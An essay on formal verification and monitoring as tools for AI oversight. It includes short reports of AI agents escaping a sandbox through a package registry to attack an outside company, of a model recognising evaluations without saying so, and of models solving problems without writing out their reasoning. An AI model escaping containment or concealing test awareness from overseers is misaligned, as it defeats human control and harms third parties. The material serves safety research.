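A learned judge can safely guide a search if a sound checker verifies the result. In Bodla and Yang's tree search, a language model scores each proposed subgoal from 0 to 100 to help decide where to search next, but only Lean can accept a proof. With Goedel-Prover-V2 as the prover and 32 attempts per problem, their method solved 26 of 659 PutnamBench problems, while plain sampling solved 18.

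## Can this pattern help oversee large models?

A person can check a Lean proof without trusting the model that wrote it or being as good at mathematics. Some researchers hope to oversee highly capable AI systems in the same way. Their case amounts to an argument with four premises.

1. People can write the property they care about as a formal statement.
2. The statement has a proof that is short enough to check.
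3. An untrusted proposer, such as a language model, can find that proof.
4. The formal model in the proof matches the real system and its surroundings.

If all four hold, a small checker is enough to establish that a system has the property, even if nobody understands how the proposer found the proof. Language models wrote many Lean proofs of new mathematical results in 2026, which is good evidence that untrusted proposers can find proofs. But a better proposer only changes the order in which candidates arrive, as Kang and Kim point out, so it cannot help if no proof exists.

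How well the other premises hold depends on what the proof is about. The proof could be about a model's weights, its likely responses to a prompt, or something it has produced, such as a program.

### Proofs about the weights

A proof about a model's weights could cover every input in a set, including inputs that nobody thought to test. Neural network verifiers provide such proofs, but for networks much smaller than large language models. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition include vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and an image classifier, VGGNet-16, with 138 million. Llama 3.3, an open language model, has 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGGNet-16 and a million times as many as the vision transformers.

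These ratios are a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGGNet-16 queries allow only one value in the image to change, while others allow all 150,528. When one value changes slightly, most neurons stay on the same side of zero and the network is close to linear. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges directly.

The vision transformers are hard to verify even though they are a two-thousandth the size of VGGNet-16, because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Their creators limited them to two or three layers and three attention heads, and changed the type of normalisation. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly, and α,β-CROWN still proved only 123 of the 200 properties.

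Even a verifier that could handle a language model with 70 billion parameters would need a useful query, which is hard to write for text. An image query can let each pixel change by up to ε, a difference that a person can hardly see. Text has no equivalent neighbourhood, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewording can leave its meaning unchanged. The set of all prompts is easy to define but enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. There is also no formal definition of a harmful answer.

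#### Compact proofs

An explanation of how a network works can shorten proofs about its weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tests this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into an algorithm that people can understand. In this case, the network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all inputs.

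Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. The explanation only affects which program the researchers write. If the explanation is poor, the program returns a low number, which is still a valid lower bound. The explanation therefore plays the same role as the slopes in α-CROWN, and the proof is sound whether a person or a learned model came up with the explanation.

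For anything the explanation leaves out, the program assumes the worst case. Suppose it needs a lower bound on f + g, where

f = −10·y and g = 10·y + z, with y either 0 or 1 and z between −0.1 and 0.1

Bounding f and g separately gives −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, because it allows y to be 1 in f and 0 in g. If the explanation shows that g depends mostly on y, the program can move the term 10·y from g to f before bounding. The two large terms then cancel, giving an exact bound of −0.1. Gross and colleagues call a general version of this the "mean+diff trick".

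The table compares four of their 102 strategies. The cubic strategy uses the fact that these networks are right on a sequence whenever they are right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers. The sub-cubic strategies also use the pattern of attention.

| Strategy | Average accuracy proved | Operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
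| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic, with the trick | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, without the trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

A valid bound can also be too weak to be useful. When one strategy used a cruder estimate of the error left over from an approximation, the proved accuracy fell from 63.3% to 0.0003%.

Gross and colleagues found that, for a fixed proof length, networks that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get tighter bounds. The bound can therefore be used to grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess explanations of a network's internal causes, whichever method produced them.

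The main obstacle is noise. One strategy replaced each of several matrices with a simple approximation. Each error was small, but the researchers could not explain why the errors did not build up when the matrices were multiplied. The proof had to assume that they did, so its bound on accuracy was trivial. This problem would be worse in deeper models. If each of 50 layers can be off by 10%, the total error is a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, when all the errors point the same way, but typically a factor of two when they are independent and mostly cancel.

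Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel. If they are right, many true claims about large models have no short proof of this kind, and a better proposer would not help. Their evidence comes from networks with a single attention layer on a toy task, so it doesn't settle the question.

Later work has used verifiers to check explanations directly. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly accounts for some behaviour, and researchers usually find circuits by heuristic methods and test them on samples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that use neural network verifiers to guarantee that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. They can also guarantee that the agreement holds under a range of changes to the activations outside the circuit, and that the circuit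 is minimal in one of several senses. The experiments used vision models, and the method only works on networks that current verifiers can handle.

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from the kind of complete explanation that a compact proof of a large model would need. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical value. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. AI systems might do the reverse-engineering instead, since a compact proof doesn't require anyone to trust the source of the explanation, but nobody has yet shown this working on a large model.

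### Bounds on what a model will write

A less ambitious target is the distribution of responses to one prompt. Each run of a language model, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to bound the chance that a response satisfies a property, without analysing the weights. The user supplies the property as an oracle, which can be any deterministic program that accepts or rejects a finished response.

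BEAVER is a form of branch and bound on text. It starts with the empty response and repeats these steps.

1. Pick the most probable response that it has not yet settled.
2. If that response is unfinished, run the model once and add every possible next token as a new branch.
3. If it is finished, run the oracle on it.

The lower bound is the total probability of the responses the oracle has accepted, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those it has rejected. Both bounds are valid after every step, regardless of the order in which branches are explored, because every possible response is either settled or a continuation of exactly one open branch.

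Suppose a model's only tokens are "name", "number" and a marker that ends the response. A response has at most two tokens and violates the property if it contains both a name and a number. The model starts with "name" with probability 0.6, starts with "number" with probability 0.1, and ends immediately with probability 0.3. After "name", it ends with probability 0.7, adds "number" with probability 0.2, and repeats "name" with probability 0.1. After "number", it is equally likely to end or to add "name".

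| Forward pass | Branch extended | Accepted | Rejected | Open | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty response | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 to 1 |
| 2 | "name" | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.78 to 0.88 |
| 3 | "number" | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | exactly 0.83 |

If the user requires a probability of at least 0.9, the second pass already proves that this prompt fails. Extending "number" before "name" would have given bounds of 0.35 to 0.95 at that point, which are valid but too wide to show whether the prompt meets the requirement.

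Wadhwa and colleagues prove that the order in which BEAVER extends partial responses is the best possible for settling every response or partial response with a probability above some tolerance ε. Any method with this goal must extend every partial response whose probability is above ε, and BEAVER extends only those. A rule that predicted where violations lie might still prove a prompt risky sooner.

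#### Results on models of up to 70 billion parameters

The experiments covered five open models and used 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with an adversarial system prompt. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that the probability of the response satisfying the property is below 0.9, and as safe if it proves that this probability is at least 0.9.

| Model | Code: risky | Code: safe | Code: open | Toxicity: risky | Toxicity: safe | Toxicity: open |
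|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Verifying a prompt took about two minutes. That time depends more on the number of forward passes than on the number of parameters, so BEAVER can handle models far too large for α,β-CROWN. Compared with a method that samples responses at random and keeps the same kind of bounds, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky on the toxicity task and 1.2 times as many on insecure code. Random sampling wastes computation because it often repeats responses.

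Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger set, so standard statistics also give a confidence interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole set. In a third task, about leaking email addresses, at least 42% of the set was risky for every model, with 95% confidence. The statistical uncertainty comes only from generalizing from the sample to the set, because the bound for each prompt is certain.

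One application is checking models that write out their reasoning before they answer. People often judge such a model by its reasoning, assuming that the answer follows from it. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two models, kept it fixed and ran BEAVER on the answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, a risk that someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

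#### Long answers and imperfect oracles

The main limit is response length, which was at most 16 or 32 tokens in these experiments. Longer responses spread the probability over so many possibilities that each is very unlikely. Suppose a model always chooses among ten equally likely tokens and never stops before the fourth. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER makes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 forward passes and stops, because every remaining branch has a probability of exactly 0.001. It has not settled any response, so the bounds are still 0 and 1.

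"Safe" also has a weak meaning here, since it allows up to one response in ten to violate the property. The guarantee also depends on the oracle's accuracy. For toxicity, the oracle is a trained classifier with a cut-off of 0.5, so the proof is about that classifier's scores. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, but reply that benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, use the same oracles. This is a good defence of BEAVER against those methods, but the oracle can still be wrong.

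### Proofs about code and plans

The most promising target for verification may be a model's output. Unlike a network, code can be structured to make a proof easy. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that people should use their most powerful networks to discover algorithms, then have AI write those algorithms as ordinary software with a proof of correctness, rather than deploy the networks directly. In this approach, which he calls "vericoding", a person writes the specification, the model writes the program and the proof, and a small checker confirms the result.

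Tegmark reports that language models can now prove that existing code meets a specification in 96% of tasks, up from 68% a year earlier. When they must also write the code, the success rate is 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. A failed attempt wastes only time, so even a 27% success rate is useful. The trusted base differs between these languages, though. Tegmark says that a proof checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python, but Dafny, which has the highest success rate, relies on a far larger automatic solver.

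Tegmark also conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to express a larger share of their knowledge as code. This seems plausible for tasks with a clear goal, such as Tegmark's example of steering a rocket to a space station, but less so for recognising a dog or advising a patient, where the hard part is writing the specification.

#### A car with a neural controller

Many products will contain a network as one component, so their proofs have to combine reasoning about code with reasoning about weights. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, divides such a proof into three lemmas. The example is a car that follows another car moving at constant speed, with a network that controls its brakes. If the gap is p, the speed difference is v and the brakes slow the car by at least B, the car can avoid a collision as long as

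p > v²/(2B)

1. The network always brakes with at least strength B when this inequality holds.
2. Any network that does so still does so after ordinary code has converted the sensor readings into the network's input format and its output back into a braking command.
3. Any controller that brakes in this way prevents a collision.

A neural network verifier can prove the first lemma, and a proof assistant is better suited to the last, which involves equations of motion. Komendantskaya's group works on a language called Vehicle that connects the two kinds of tool. In April 2025 it supported one verifier, Marabou, and one proof assistant, Agda.

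The example, which Komendantskaya presents as a toy, also shows how a specification can go wrong. A car that followed the specification literally would brake hard whenever it had plenty of room, so it would never hit anything but would be useless in traffic.

#### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

The broadest proposal of this kind is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If this worked, the guarantee would cover the system's effects in the world as well as its outputs.

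Critics question the first two components. People may not be able to write down what they mean by safety, and testing for safety raises the same difficulty. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) would like to ask, for example, whether a model has an objective that it would not admit to. Steinhardt's proposed assistant would first have to turn such a question into a criterion that experiments can test, and a formal proof needs an even more exact criterion.

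The world model may also be wrong. The car in the example needs 10 metres to avoid a collision if the speed difference is 10 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. On a wet road, the brakes might slow it by only 4, and it would need 12.5 metres. If the gap is 11 metres, the proof is valid but the cars still collide. The car could measure its own braking and raise an alarm if the braking is weaker than the model assumes, but the alarm might come too late.

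Kang and Kim describe a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI tested agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment. The agents escaped through the package registry, a service for downloading software and the only part of the environment connected to the internet. Roughly 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment and considered it secure, but in those tests it treated the registry only as a channel for fetching software. The registry could also be made to send requests of its own. Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the same assumption about the registry would have been valid, but that the agents would still have escaped.

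Supporters reasonably answer part of this criticism by pointing out that a specification can be useful without capturing all of safety. For example, "this program never opens a network connection" is narrow but valuable. Developers can also prove something about the container instead of the model inside it. They write the container themselves, so they can keep it small and design it with a proof in mind. Kang and Kim recommend building systems this way from the start, because some safe programs cannot be proved safe. But the proof must cover every route out of the container, and a developer who overlooks a route will also leave it out of the formal model used in the proof.

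### Two weaker substitutes for proof

If no short proof exists, people may settle for an estimate. Gross and colleagues suggest this as a possible way to avoid the build-up of worst-case errors. They refer to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also funded the work on compact proofs. The paper introduces heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone gives a reason not to.

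Suppose a model fails only when two neurons are both highly active, and each is highly active on one input in 1,000. Without more information, a proof can't bound the failure rate below one in 1,000, because the two might always be highly active together. If we instead treat the neurons as independent, as in a heuristic argument, we can multiply the two rates and estimate one in a million. Heuristic estimates are attractive for failures too rare to show up in testing, but this one may rise to one in 1,000 if someone later notices that both neurons respond to the same feature.

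A heuristic argument is therefore risky when it comes from an untrusted proposer. The proposer could present every consideration that lowers the estimate and leave out the one that raises it. Even if a checker confirmed each step, the conclusion would still be far too optimistic. A proof doesn't carry this risk, because omitted facts can't make its conclusion false.

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee, based on ranking a sample. Suppose a developer draws 999 prompts at random from a model's normal traffic and scores each response for toxicity, and the tenth-highest score is 0.3. The response to the next prompt from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking, so the chance that it scores above 0.3 is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This bound holds on average over the random choice of both the sample and the new prompt.

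The calculation does not depend on the model's size or how it works. NNV and its successor, n2v, both have a probabilistic mode for large networks that uses conformal prediction. In this setting, a heuristic usually predicts the network's output, and the sample determines how wide a margin to put around the prediction. A poor predictor makes the margin wider but does not invalidate the guarantee.

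| Method | What it provides | Effect of a bad proposer | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A fact about every input in the set | No proof, or a loose bound | A faulty checker, specification or world model |
| Heuristic argument | The best estimate from the arguments so far | Possibly a false sense of safety | A connection that nobody mentioned |
| Conformal prediction | A rate for random inputs from one source | A wide margin | Inputs from a different source, or an attacker |

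Conformal prediction keeps an unreliable heuristic separate from a reliable check, although the check supports a weaker claim. Its weakness is that it assumes future inputs resemble the sample, while a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Some evidence suggests that models do recognise tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped reveal cases in which the model appeared to recognise internally that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output.

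The tool uses two language models. One turns a vector of activations into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. This is a partial check, since the right vector cannot be reconstructed from a description that carries no information. But training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, and the two models could in principle come to use words in ways a human reader would misunderstand. The descriptions are useful guesses that no sound procedure verifies, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main findings with other methods.

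Such tools are becoming more important because reading what a model writes, the alternative, is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs interpretability-based monitors in production, but in a December 2026 update Lindsey judges them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

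A monitor can still help a developer choose which prompts to verify first. The developer could start by running BEAVER on the prompts it flags as suspicious. A false alarm would waste two minutes of computation. A missed case would be more serious if the developer skipped verification because the monitor hadn't flagged the prompt.

### What a safety proof still assumes

Suppose someone does prove that a system is safe. The safety of a program is what logicians call a Π₁ statement: it says that every one of infinitely many cases passes a test that a computer can run. Its opposite, that some case fails, is a Σ₁ statement, and a single example establishes it. An attacker therefore needs one working exploit, while a defender needs an argument that covers every case. (A real computer has finitely many states, but with n bits of memory there are up to 2ⁿ of them, so nobody can check them all one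 by one.)

Kang and Kim argue that the proof moves the remaining risk to the specification, the match between the formal model and the deployed system, the proof checker, and the theory behind the checker. The checker must accept only valid proofs, and the theory must be consistent, meaning that no contradiction can be proved in it.

A theory only needs to be consistent for the safety claims it proves to be true. Suppose it proved a program safe, but some run of the program broke the safety rule. Tracing that run step by step would give a proof in the theory that the program is unsafe. The theory would then prove both that the program is safe and that it is not, so it would be inconsistent.

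But "this theory is consistent" and "this checker accepts only valid proofs" are themselves Π₁ statements, so testing cannot prove them. Gödel showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger theory may prove it, but then the stronger theory's consistency is in question. Developers can prove a checker correct, but they need another checker to verify that proof.

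Safety proofs are still useful, because they let thousands of systems share the same two assumptions about the theory and the checker, which many people then have a reason to examine. Without proofs, each new system rests on its own unproved claim, supported only by the tests it passed. Mathematicians have studied the consistency of such theories for about a century, but the checkers have had much less scrutiny. Lean's kernel, for example, accepted proofs of a contradiction until August 2026.
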